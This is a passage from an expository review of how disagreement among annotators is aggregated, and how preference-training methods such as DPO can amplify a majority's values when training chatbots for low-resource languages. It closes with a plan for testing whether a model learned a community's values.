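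5. Give each text one label per cluster, decided by a vote among the cluster's members who labelled it. If they tie, keep all the labels where the task allows several, or bring in another rater.
6. Train a model to predict each cluster's label.
7. For a new text, take a majority vote among the predictions.

If the same people labelled every text, the method skips the grouping and treats each person as a cluster.

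In the Nigerian Pidgin sentiment data, for example, clustering split eleven raters into groups of three, three and five. One rater had labelled 46.3% of the texts and another only 3.9%. Two of the groups had 9,736 and 8,208 training texts, but the third had only 1,266. If the third group held the minority view, the model had the least data for learning that view even after clustering.

Grouping raters by agreement can also put together people who don't share an outlook. Two raters may agree because they misunderstood the same instruction or because both label nearly everything "neutral". The Setswana students whom Abdulmumin and colleagues studied agreed far more when they labelled a tweet within a minute of each other, so an algorithm like this could group people by when they worked. Raters with no texts in common can't be compared. The vote within each cluster then discards some of the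 disagreement that remains.

Belay and colleagues report large gains over training on majority labels when one model has a separate output for each cluster. Average macro-F1 (out of 100) rose from 42.7 to 54.1 for sentiment, from 45.1 to 49.2 for emotion and from 61.2 to 73.9 for hate speech. Majority labels gave the best result in only three datasets.

Clustering can't explain most of these gains. Only 15 of the datasets had more raters overall than labels per text, so in the others every "cluster" was one person. In 11 of those 15, separate models for each cluster beat separate models for each rater.

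The majority-label baselines also appear weak. On Mozambican Portuguese sentiment, the baseline scored 26.5, the same score a model would get by calling every text neutral. On Nigerian Pidgin, it scored 23.5, slightly below the 23.7 a model would get by calling every text negative. These models had apparently learned almost nothing. Belay and colleagues trained every model for three passes through the data, while *AfriHate* used twenty. In the 12 African languages that both papers tested for hate speech, *AfriHate*'s version of the same model, trained on majority labels, averaged 73.1. Belay and colleagues' majority-label baseline averaged 62.4, and their version with one output per cluster averaged 73.9. The comparison is rough because the papers divided the data differently, but most of the advantage of using one output per cluster may come from a weak baseline.

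A more basic problem is that the scoring can ignore accurate predictions of minority views. After training on separate perspectives, Belay and colleagues combine the predictions by majority vote and compare the result with the original majority labels. Even if the third cluster's output perfectly predicted how its members would judge every new tweet, the vote would overrule it whenever it differed from both other clusters, and its accuracy on those tweets would not raise the score. A higher score therefore shows that individual judgements help a model predict the majority, which is useful, but it doesn't show that the model has preserved minority views. Belay and colleagues suggest using soft labels for the final evaluation in future.

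*Building Arabic NLP from the Ground Up* (2026), a review of twenty years of work on Arabic, recommends reporting results against majority labels, soft labels and individual raters, so that readers can see how much the choice matters. It also warns against having an expert settle disagreements, because a model trained on the expert's labels learns the expert's perspective, even if the guidelines sound neutral.

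### Which raters the models predict well

Giving each rater a separate output may still not represent everyone equally. In *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) tested 15 algorithms on 46 English datasets. They hid some of each rater's labels, had the algorithms predict them and looked for patterns in whose labels the algorithms got wrong.

For each rater, they calculated a disagreement score, the average share of other raters who rated the same text differently. Raters with higher scores were harder to predict. Each standard deviation of extra disagreement raised the squared error by 0.025 on a scale where the full range of ratings counts as 1, or by 250 on a scale of 0 to 100. A typical error of 20 points, for example, would rise to about 25.

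The number of labels a person had supplied made no significant difference to how hard that person was to predict. This surprised Lowmanstone and colleagues, who had expected people with fewer labels to be harder.

*Human Label Variation in Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition* (2026) found a similar pattern in a task with little moral content: deciding how two pieces of text relate when no word such as "because" connects them. Its model was notably worse at predicting the labels of workers who seldom agreed with the majority. Two workers chose "no relation" unusually often, and the model kept predicting some other relation for them. The paper also warns that training can favour the most prolific raters. This fits poorly with Lowmanstone and colleagues' result, so the effect may depend on the task or the algorithm.

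Perspectivist models may well fail the people they are meant to serve, but some raters disagree with others because they answer carelessly, and no algorithm can predict random answers. Lowmanstone and colleagues relied on the datasets' creators to remove invalid labels. A study that also had raters answer some items more than once could check whether the models did badly on people who were unusual but consistent. If they did, that would be much stronger evidence of bias against minority views.

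Lowmanstone and colleagues suggest that dataset creators who want accurate models should focus on guidelines that increase agreement. This could be bad advice for a project trying to record a community's values, because strict guidelines leave less room for raters' own views. *Building Arabic NLP from the Ground Up* similarly argues that the field's demand for clean labels pushes researchers towards questions on which people already agree.

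### The costs of keeping every judgement

Supporters of perspectivist annotation argue that people can sincerely disagree about what is rude, hateful or sexist, and that a project shouldn't let the size of its panel or a rule for ties settle those disagreements by accident. Critics raise both practical and moral objections.

Computing power is the smallest of the practical problems. In an example from Belay and colleagues, training a separate model for each of eleven raters takes about 25 gigabytes of memory and 35 minutes on one graphics processor, though they call this approach very demanding. Even this much computing is unnecessary if the raters share one model with separate outputs.

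The shortage of labels is more serious. Xu and Jurgens find that the most successful methods use partial pooling, in which the estimate for each rater starts at the group average and moves towards the rater's own record as labels accumulate. Suppose that raters flag 30% of comments on average, and that the model gives this average as much weight as 20 labels. A strict rater who has flagged 6 of 10 comments gets an estimate of (6 + 6) / (10 + 20), or 40%. After flagging 120 of 200, the same rater gets (120 + 6) / (200 + 20), or 57%. Pooling makes sense because 10 labels are weak evidence, but it pulls the estimate for an unusual rater with few labels towards the majority.

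This doesn't contradict Lowmanstone and colleagues' finding on the number of labels. They estimated the effect of that number across all raters, most of whom are fairly typical and lose little when assumed to be so. A shortage of labels could still matter a lot for unusual raters.

A model also has no output for a rater who wasn't in its training data. *Learning Moral Diversity* (2026) describes earlier work that adapts a trained model to a new rater from a few examples, which reduces the cost of labelling. People's own labels predict their judgements better than demographics do, so thirty labels from an elderly farmer will probably help more than knowing the farmer's age and occupation.

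Keeping individual labels also adds to the privacy problem of small panels. MuDAS has one woman per dialect, so if the released data identified raters by gender, anybody who knew a particular woman had taken part could work out which votes were hers. Bazaid and Zubiaga give researchers access to the data only on request. A model output trained on one rater's labels reveals more than a list of past votes, because it predicts what that person would say about religious or political posts they never saw. A contributor who agreed to label 500 comments may not have realised they were agreeing to this.

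Clusters offer some privacy, but none if a cluster contains only one person. Juries need more personal information than the other methods. Belay and colleagues note that the original version of jury learning used details such as race, political affiliation and religiosity. Xu and Jurgens add that predictions for a small group with few labels may reflect stereotypes about it, so its members may give up their privacy and still be misrepresented.

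A system often has to act on one view, and choosing which one is a moral problem. A model can predict that A and B would allow a joke and that C would block it, but a filter must either allow it or block it. The developer could follow the majority, the people the joke is about or whoever is strictest. Preserving a minority's judgement doesn't show that it should prevail. The 20% who disagree might be the targets of a slur who recognise it when others don't, or they might be people who find the slur funny.

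Unlike a filter, a chatbot asked whether a joke would suit a wedding can describe both reactions, and soft labels are well suited to training it to do so. But when someone asks for a joke, the chatbot must still either tell this one or leave it out. Preference pairs raise the same problem because a standard reward model merges everyone's choices into one score.

Jury learning at least makes the developer write down the jury's composition. People can read and dispute a rule such as eight southerners and four northerners, whereas few users of *AfriHate* would guess what happened to tied votes in Tigrinya. Perspectivist methods can't determine the right composition, which is a political question. For a small language, the community should probably answer it before a developer does.

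### When a single label is enough

For some tasks, such as marking the verbs in a sentence, Belay and colleagues accept that one label, even from one person, may be adequate. The same goes for checking arithmetic or the date of a public holiday. When speakers disagree about these things, the dissenter is usually mistaken or using another dialect. The project should record a dialect difference with a dialect tag, not as a difference in values.

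A single label is also reasonable when raters are applying a definition that the community has already agreed on, because speakers could argue about the definition at the meeting where it was written. If 20% of them lost that argument, they at least had the chance to make their case. They don't get that chance when three raters they don't know outvote them.

A majority label can be defensible for contested items too, when everybody has to live under the same decision. A forum can't delete a post for some readers and keep it for others without splitting into several forums. The majority label is then a decision about what to do, and the developer shouldn't present it as a fact about what the community thinks. The project could still train on soft labels and choose the deletion threshold openly.

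None of these cases is a reason to delete the individual judgements. A project can calculate a majority label from them whenever it needs one, but it can't recover them from the label. Storing them takes one extra column per rater. For a small language, the sensible default is to keep them, restrict access if outsiders could identify the raters, and publish the share of votes for each label along with the rule for ties.

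## Checking whether the trained model learned the contributors' values

Individual judgements show whose views are in a dataset, but not what a model learned from it. Suppose a chatbot trained on Hausa data advises a user to decline a wedding invitation by sending word through a relative. The advice may reflect the contributors' norms, but the model could also have learned it from web pages during pretraining or from English preference data.

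### Three claims and the evidence for each

People who worry that a handful of contributors have shaped a chatbot are usually making three claims at once.

| Claim | Comparison needed |
|---|---|
| The data is skewed | Contributors' judgements against other speakers' judgements of the same items |
| The skew changed the model | The trained model against copies trained on different data |
| The change affects users | People who use one version against people randomly assigned another |

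For the second claim, the developer can measure the overall effect of the community's data by comparing the model with a copy trained without it. To isolate the effect of the skew, the developer also needs a copy trained on the same amount of data from a better-balanced group.

A reward model can reflect a group's opinions without passing them on to the language model it is used to train. Ryan, Held and Yang (2024), in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, tested Starling, an openly available reward model, on 554 questions about countries, such as which one has the best flag. On average, it ranked 99.4% of other countries below the United States, and its rankings closely matched Americans' opinions in a 2017 Gallup poll. But the language model trained with Starling did not reproduce these rankings, and instead ranked countries much as other models with the same pretrained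 base did. Ryan and colleagues suggest that if such questions don't come up in training, the way the reward model scores answers to them has no effect.

The third claim has the least evidence. *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which AI suggestions pushed people's writing towards Western styles. That work shows an effect on users, but not that any particular group of contributors caused it. A model might also change mainly on questions that users rarely ask.

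### How pooling turns a majority into near-unanimity

A simple example shows how a skew in the data could change a model. Suppose that raters compare two replies, X and Y, to the same prompt. Group A supplies 80% of the comparisons and prefers X 90% of the time. Group B supplies 20% and prefers X 10% of the time. The pooled preference for X is

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 74% rate of choosing X corresponds to a reward difference of log(0.74 / 0.26), or about 1.05. A reward model with that difference predicts that a rater will choose X 74% of the time, which is wrong for both groups.

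DPO can exaggerate the majority's preference much further. Under its definition of reward, training reaches the ideal optimum when

β × (change in the log odds of X over Y) = 1.05

*MixDPO* (Imai, Heydari and colleagues, 2026) calls 0.1 a common default for β. At that value, the log odds of X over Y rise by about 10.5, which multiplies the odds by about 35,000. If the model was equally likely to give either reply before training, it will now give Y about once for every 35,000 times it gives X. If Y was a thousand times more likely than X before training, X will now be about 35 times more likely than Y.

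The result depends heavily on how many comparisons each group supplies.

| Group A's share of comparisons | Pooled preference for X | Increase in the odds of X |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | None |
| 55% | 54% | 5-fold |
| 60% | 58% | 25-fold |
| 80% | 74% | 35,000-fold |

If the two groups are the same size in the community, the whole increase in the last row comes from recruitment. With β at 1, the odds would rise only 2.8-fold, and a model that started with equal odds would give X 74% of the time.

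These figures assume enough comparisons to measure the proportions exactly, a model that can adjust its answer to this prompt without affecting others, and training that reaches the optimum. Real training usually stops well short of the optimum. Many prompts also have only one rater, so the recorded preference is 100% and the ideal odds have no upper limit.

Experiments don't always follow the formula either. At the ideal optimum, a smaller β should make DPO move a model's opinions more, but when Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tried several values of β in *Value Drifts*, smaller values moved opinions less. The 35,000-fold figure is therefore best treated as an illustration of how DPO can amplify a majority, not as a forecast for a real chatbot.

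### Hidden context and the Borda count

Neither the reward model nor DPO uses the rater's group as an input. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such missing information "hidden context", meaning anything that affects raters' choices but isn't an input to the model. The term also covers differences in instructions, for example when a developer merges comparisons about helpfulness with comparisons about harmlessness.

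They proved that standard preference learning with hidden context ranks responses by Borda count, a measure taken from the voting rule of the same name. A response's Borda count is the average probability that it beats the alternatives. With two responses, the one that wins more comparisons ranks higher, which is X in the example above.

When raters rank three replies, the majority's favourite can lose. This can happen if 60% of raters rank the replies X, Y, Z and the other 40% rank them Y, Z, X.

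| Reply | Chance of beating each alternative | Average |
|---|---|---|
| X | 60% against Y, 60% against Z | 60% |
| Y | 40% against X, 100% against Z | 70% |
| Z | 40% against X, 0% against Y | 20% |

Y gets the highest reward, although most raters prefer X to both Y and Z. Without Z, X would win. Whoever writes the replies can therefore change the winner by adding one that every rater considers worse than Y.

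The Borda count also ignores how much a choice matters to people. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on university admissions. If 80% of the raters come from wealthy families, most will prefer answers that leave out a grant for poorer students. Wealthy students gain slightly from a shorter answer, but a poor student might lose the chance to go to university.

As a partial remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues train a reward model to estimate a range of possible scores for each response instead of a single number. A wide range may mean that raters disagree for reasons missing from the data. A language project could use these ranges to choose which items to show to more speakers, but it would still have to find out who disagreed and why.

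### Models trained on different groups of raters

Pooling matters only if training on different people's judgements produces different models. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany through Prolific. Each person rated five responses to prompts about gender, using five-point scales for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, helpfulness and stereotypical bias, which produced 27,375 ratings. An uncensored language model had written the responses, and the researchers had them translated for the German participants.

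Raters gave different scores on the same scale for 85.3% of the 1,761 responses. Men rated responses 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did. These group comparisons come from a regression on ordered ratings, so the percentages probably describe differences in odds rather than average scores.

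The researchers then used DPO to train seven language models on equal numbers of ratings from contrasting groups, and GPT-4o-mini scored their outputs. Models trained on women's ratings were 3.4 percentage points less toxic than those trained on men's. On emotional awareness, models trained on liberals' ratings scored 5.0 points higher than those trained on conservatives', and models trained on White participants' ratings scored 4.7 points higher than those trained on Black participants'.

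This is good evidence that the choice of raters can change a model, because the amount of data and the training method stayed the same. However, the effects are fairly small. With about three raters per response, the groups can't all have rated the same responses, so differences between the responses may have contributed to the effects.

The emotional-awareness results are harder to interpret. Conservative and Black participants gave the original responses higher scores for emotional awareness, yet the models trained on their ratings scored lower. Generous raters may distinguish less sharply between good and bad responses, which would give DPO less to learn from. GPT-4o-mini's scores for emotional awareness may also be closer to those that liberal and White participants would give. GPT-4o-mini agreed with human experts 85% of the time, but Black participants might still have disagreed with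 its scores and preferred the model trained on their own ratings.

### Whether lower toxicity means fairer representation

Ali and colleagues also compared five ways of handling disagreement. The table shows how much each one changed toxicity compared with the original models.

| Ratings used in training | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every rating | −0.242 |
| The average rating | −0.229 |
| The majority rating | −0.158 |
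| The first rater's rating | −0.146 |
| Only ratings on which everyone agreed | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than majority voting did. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement contains useful information about safety, and that inclusive methods make models safer.

But averaging the ratings worked almost as well as keeping every rating, even though an average merges everyone's views into one number, just as a majority vote does. The advantage may therefore come mainly from using more of the information on the five-point scale, and not from preserving minority views. A separate test supports this explanation, since the full scale reduced toxicity about 22% more than an agree-or-disagree format. The amount of data probably matters too. There were 5,475 toxicity ratings, but if the raters agreed on only about 15% of responses, the last method used roughly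 260 responses.

Lower toxicity isn't evidence of fair representation. A chatbot that refused every request would get a very low toxicity score without representing anyone's values. A model trained only on women's ratings was less toxic than one trained only on men's, but that doesn't make it fairer to leave men out. In a community where friends show affection through insults, a model that reflected local norms might score as more toxic.

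Ali and colleagues could have tested representation by asking new participants from each group to compare the finished models. If keeping every rating served minorities better than majority voting, minority participants should have preferred the model trained on every rating. The toxicity results make the method promising for safety, but they don't show whether it serves minorities better.

Ali and colleagues also found that the training method can matter more than the choice of raters. With the same data on toxicity and emotional awareness, DPO reduced toxicity by 0.159, while GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, reduced it by 0.020. Two developers could therefore train noticeably different models on the same judgements from a community.

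### What happens to less common preferences

Researchers can study how models treat particular groups only if datasets record who supplied each judgement. Ryan and colleagues note that most human-written preference datasets before 2024 did not report their raters' demographics. PRISM, released in 2024, linked chatbot conversations to the backgrounds of about 1,500 participants in 75 countries. But Agarwal and colleagues point out that over 65% of participants were white and over 40% came from the United States or Britain. PRISM included nine people from India, nine from Japan, and one each from Brazil and Malaysia.

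Two studies from 2026 look for signs that models represent some groups worse than others. In *The Ghost Annotator*, Lai, Urbinati and colleagues (2026) had four small Llama and Qwen models label harmful content in four datasets. They focused on "ghost predictions", which are labels that a model chose but no human rater had given. They used three numbers to summarise how unexpected each rater's labels were given the model's probabilities, then compared these summaries with a similar one for each model's ghost predictions.

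Only one dataset had enough demographic information to compare groups. Its largest group was 169 men aged 18 to 30 from Sub-Saharan Africa. When the researchers built the models' summaries from the other three datasets, about 22% of these men were in the quarter of raters most similar to the models, compared with about 29% of women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania. The pattern was the same in all 12 combinations of model and dataset. Lai and colleagues conclude that recruiting more raters from a group won't by itself bring models closer to that group's judgements. They suspect that the models' pretraining text under-represents African perspectives.

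There are several reasons to be cautious about this. If the group were no different from other raters, we would expect 25% of its members to be in the most similar quarter, and a sample of 169 could easily produce 22% by chance. The 12 results are nearly identical, so they may reflect how the method summarises raters more than 12 separate findings. When the researchers built the summaries from the dataset these men helped to label, the men were the least similar group for only two of the four models. All four models had already gone through post-training, so the study can't show whether pretraining caused the difference.

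*Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (Galatolo and Beloucif, 2026) examines activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text, and compares their averages for preferred and rejected responses. With standard preference datasets, the two averages were up to 40% further apart after post-training than before. With PRISM, the averages were clearly separate in the pretrained model but much closer together, or indistinguishable, after post-training.

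Galatolo and Beloucif conclude that post-training erases a model's internal distinction between good and bad responses when people's preferences differ from those the model was trained on. If so, a developer shouldn't use a standard chatbot to judge responses for a community with unusual preferences. But the participants in PRISM, the dataset used in the study, were mostly white and often American or British, so it is an imperfect test of neglected groups. The average activations for good and bad responses can also move closer together without the distinction disappearing, because a small but consistent difference may still be enough to tell the responses apart. The study also didn't test whether the change in activations made the models' answers less acceptable to PRISM's participants.

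They also propose a way to expand a small set of preference data. A developer trains a simple classifier on the activations for about 500 labelled pairs, uses it to label up to 50,000 more, and trains the chatbot on the larger set. This could make preference training affordable in a small language, but the classifier makes many mistakes. With one small Qwen model, it matched the original label on 58–75% of pairs, depending on the dataset. If five people labelled the first 500 pairs, the labels on the other 50,000 would also depend on their judgements.

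### Pretraining text, English data and transfer between languages

Everything else a model has learned can weaken the effect of a project's data. Bhatia and colleagues tested Llama and Qwen models throughout post-training to find out when models acquire their opinions. They asked the models 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, and used GPT-4o to classify each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed.

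Supervised fine-tuning quickly changed how a small Llama model answered questions about immigration. One dataset, WildChat, consists of real conversations with an OpenAI chatbot, and 72.3% of its relevant examples were neutral. Training on it raised the model's probability of giving a neutral answer by 38 percentage points, mostly in the first tenth of training. In another dataset, Alpaca, most of the relevant examples were supportive, and training on it moved the same model towards supportive answers. Neither dataset's creators had set out to teach opinions about immigration.

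Further training on two popular preference datasets usually changed the model's opinions much less, although support for action on climate change rose by up to 27 points. Bhatia and colleagues found that the preferred and rejected responses in these datasets mostly took similar positions and differed in style. When they made pairs whose responses took opposite positions, DPO changed the model's opinions substantially. DPO worked best when it reinforced an opinion the model already leaned towards.

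A project that wants a model to learn its community's values should therefore put considerable effort into written answers and make sure that the responses in each preference pair express different values. The contributors who write the first examples may influence the model more than the larger number who rank responses later.

English data can easily outweigh a small project's contribution. *When Data is the Algorithm* examined open DPO datasets, found that most were 96–99% English, and combined five of them into a mixture of 190,000 pairs. If a project added 3,000 pairs in Hausa, they would make up about 1.6% of the total. The study didn't select pairs by language because earlier work had found little connection between language and performance. However, its benchmarks are in English, so they would not reveal a loss of local norms.

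The English data may also change how a model answers in other languages. Ryan and colleagues gave models 245 survey questions before and after post-training, and measured how closely each model's answers matched those of people in each of seven countries. Before post-training, Llama 2 matched Nigerian opinion better than American opinion by 2.5 percentage points, but its chat version matched American opinion better by 3.5 points. All the models they tested also moved towards American opinion relative to opinion in Jordan and China, but not significantly relative to opinion in Germany or Australia.

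This is evidence that post-training as a whole can change whose opinions a model resembles. But Ryan and colleagues used models that other developers had already trained, so they couldn't identify which data or raters were responsible. Their dialect test, in which models guessed a secret word from a transcript of a game, has the same limitation. Before post-training, the models did about equally well with American, Indian and Nigerian speakers. Afterwards, they did better with all three, but the gap between dialects grew to as much as 17.1 percentage points.

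Skills can transfer between languages even when the training data is mostly English. The fine-tuning data for Tülu, one of the models Ryan and colleagues tested, was 13.1% non-English, largely by accident. Tülu's reading comprehension improved in all nine languages tested, including Swahili and Telugu. But on a separate question-answering task, every model got worse in Bengali, which had only 71 examples in Tülu's fine-tuning data.

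Better reading comprehension in Swahili doesn't show whether the model learned Swahili speakers' values. Agarwal and colleagues cite earlier research in which models built for particular regions learned the local language but continued to reflect American values. Galatolo and Beloucif studied several low-resource African languages, but tested only whether activations revealed the sentiment of a text. Their classifier was over 70% accurate in most of the languages and 58–60% in Amharic. MuDAS comes closer to testing values, though it trained models to classify sexism and used the same nine raters for training and testing.

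### Using surveys instead of a small pool of raters

Surveys can reach people whom a language project would struggle to recruit. Agarwal and colleagues built PLURAL from the Integrated Values Survey, for which trained interviewers questioned 156,658 people in 92 countries. The released dataset covers 100 people from each of 20 countries, chosen to match their country's mix of sex, age and education.

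The researchers kept 41 groups of survey questions about how people should behave or what goals are worth pursuing. For each person and each group, a language model received the person's answers and background and wrote five scenarios, each with one response that fitted those answers and one that contradicted them. This produced about 20,500 preference pairs per country.

One pair is based on the survey answers of a Brazilian woman in her fifties. In it, the user's co-workers are planning an unofficial strike after two accidents at their factory, and the preferred response advises against joining. The woman's answers determined which side to favour, but a language model invented the factory and wrote the arguments. The researchers checked 50 pairs by hand and found that 98% reflected the survey answers, though a few had implausible details, such as a cannabis shop in Japan.

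To test PLURAL, Agarwal and colleagues trained a separate copy of Llama for each of five countries. They gave each copy about 900 everyday dilemmas, used GPT-5 Mini to score the answers on nine cultural dimensions, and compared the scores with those from GLOBE, an older study of middle managers. Training reduced the average error by between 15.7% (Japan) and 27.7% (India). In a smaller test for India, PLURAL reduced the error by 18.1%, while the same amount of data based on invented Indian personas reduced it by 7.0%, so the real survey answers evidently helped.

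However, the five trained models were very similar to one another, retaining only about 18% of the variation between the countries' GLOBE profiles. The India model's error fell by 0.36 points on a seven-point scale, from 1.30 to 0.94, but the trained models differed from one another by only 0.09 on average. If the India model was a typical distance from the others, a model trained on another country's data would have achieved at least three-quarters of that improvement. Much of the benefit may therefore come from a general change in how the model answers rather than from learning specifically Indian values. Supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses retained more of the variation, but still at most 30%.

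Human evaluators in India, Brazil and Japan also chose which of two responses was more typical of their country's values. They had a 66% chance of choosing PLURAL's response over the original model's. The preference was clear in India and Japan but not statistically significant in Brazil. These figures probably overstate the difference in ordinary use, because the researchers picked prompts on which the models' automated scores differed most. In another test, against a model trained on Zhang and colleagues' Community Alignment dataset, PLURAL did significantly better in India but not in Brazil.

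For low-resource languages, PLURAL's main advantage is that its respondents are much more representative than a handful of volunteers. But all its text is in English, and it groups people by country, so Shona and Ndebele speakers in Zimbabwe share a single sample of 100. A survey about work, family and obedience also can't teach a model how to tease a cousin or address an elder. The shortage of raters was a problem again during evaluation, when Agarwal and colleagues couldn't recruit enough people on Prolific to judge the Zimbabwean and Malaysian models.

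PLURAL also reproduces views that a developer may not want a chatbot to promote, such as the belief that men have more right to a job than women. Agarwal and colleagues deliberately left decisions about such views to others. A representative survey can show how common an opinion is, but a developer and community still have to decide whether a chatbot should recommend it.

A small project could use the survey more cheaply by asking its contributors the same questions and comparing their answers with those of the national sample, or preferably with those of respondents who speak the language, if the survey records language. If all five contributors reject an opinion that half the country holds, the project knows to look for additional contributors who hold it. PLURAL's synthetic pairs could then supplement the contributors' work on broad moral questions, while local speakers continue to supply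 the language, manners and jokes.

### A test plan for a small language

The most useful test would compare versions of a model that differ only in the community's data, and have speakers who did not contribute judge the results. A project could do it as follows:

1. Before training, recruit a separate panel of speakers through different contacts from those used to find the contributors. Include the main age groups, education levels and dialects.
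2. Train three copies of the same model. The first gets no community data. The second gets the community's data. The third gets the same amount of data in the same language, translated from English. Repeat the training a few times, because random differences between runs can look like differences in values.
3. Write new prompts on subjects where values are likely to matter, such as family disputes, religion and insults. Write them in each major dialect, and keep them out of all the training data.
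4. Have a fluent speaker correct the language in every model's answers without changing the advice. Otherwise, the panel may prefer a response only because its grammar is better.
5. Show the answers in random order, without saying which model wrote them. Ask panel members which answer they prefer and, separately, which most people in their community would prefer.
6. Ask the original contributors to judge the same answers.

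The pattern of results would help distinguish several explanations.

| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Contributors prefer the community version, but the panel doesn't | The model learned values particular to the contributors |
| Both groups prefer the community version to the other two | The model learned values that the contributors share with other speakers |
| Both prefer the community and translated versions equally, and more than the version without either | Extra data in the language helped, but local values made little difference |
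| Neither group prefers the community version | The data had little effect, or its effect was unwelcome |

The project should report these results for each group and dialect as well as overall. Imai and colleagues trained a small Llama model on PRISM and, separately, on Community Alignment. Both resulting models tended to favour the preferred responses less strongly for education groups that had supplied fewer comparisons. The overall average did not show this, so they also calculated an average that gives each group equal weight.

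The number of people on the panel matters more than the number of answers each person judges. Suppose each of 40 older speakers compares 25 pairs of answers, and how often they choose the community version typically varies by 15 percentage points from person to person. The margin of error for the group is then about 5 points either way. With only five older speakers, it would be nearly 19 points, even if each of them judged hundreds of pairs. A project that can't find 40 people per dialect should combine some groups or report that its results are uncertain.

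If speakers can't supply enough data to train a better-balanced version, the project can reweight the existing data and train another copy. The original imbalance probably affected the model if the panel's dialect speakers prefer the reweighted version. If reweighting makes no difference, the imbalance may not matter much, or the underrepresented group may have supplied too few examples for any weighting to help.

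To find out whether users are affected, the developer could randomly assign consenting users to a version trained with the community's data or one trained without it for several weeks. Researchers could then compare the messages people in each group write with the chatbot's help, whether they follow its advice, and whether they think it understands people like them. A Hausa speaker who ignores the chatbot's advice about wedding invitations is barely affected by it, whichever contributors it came from. But if many users start declining invitations in a way their relatives find rude, the chatbot has also affected people who never used it.
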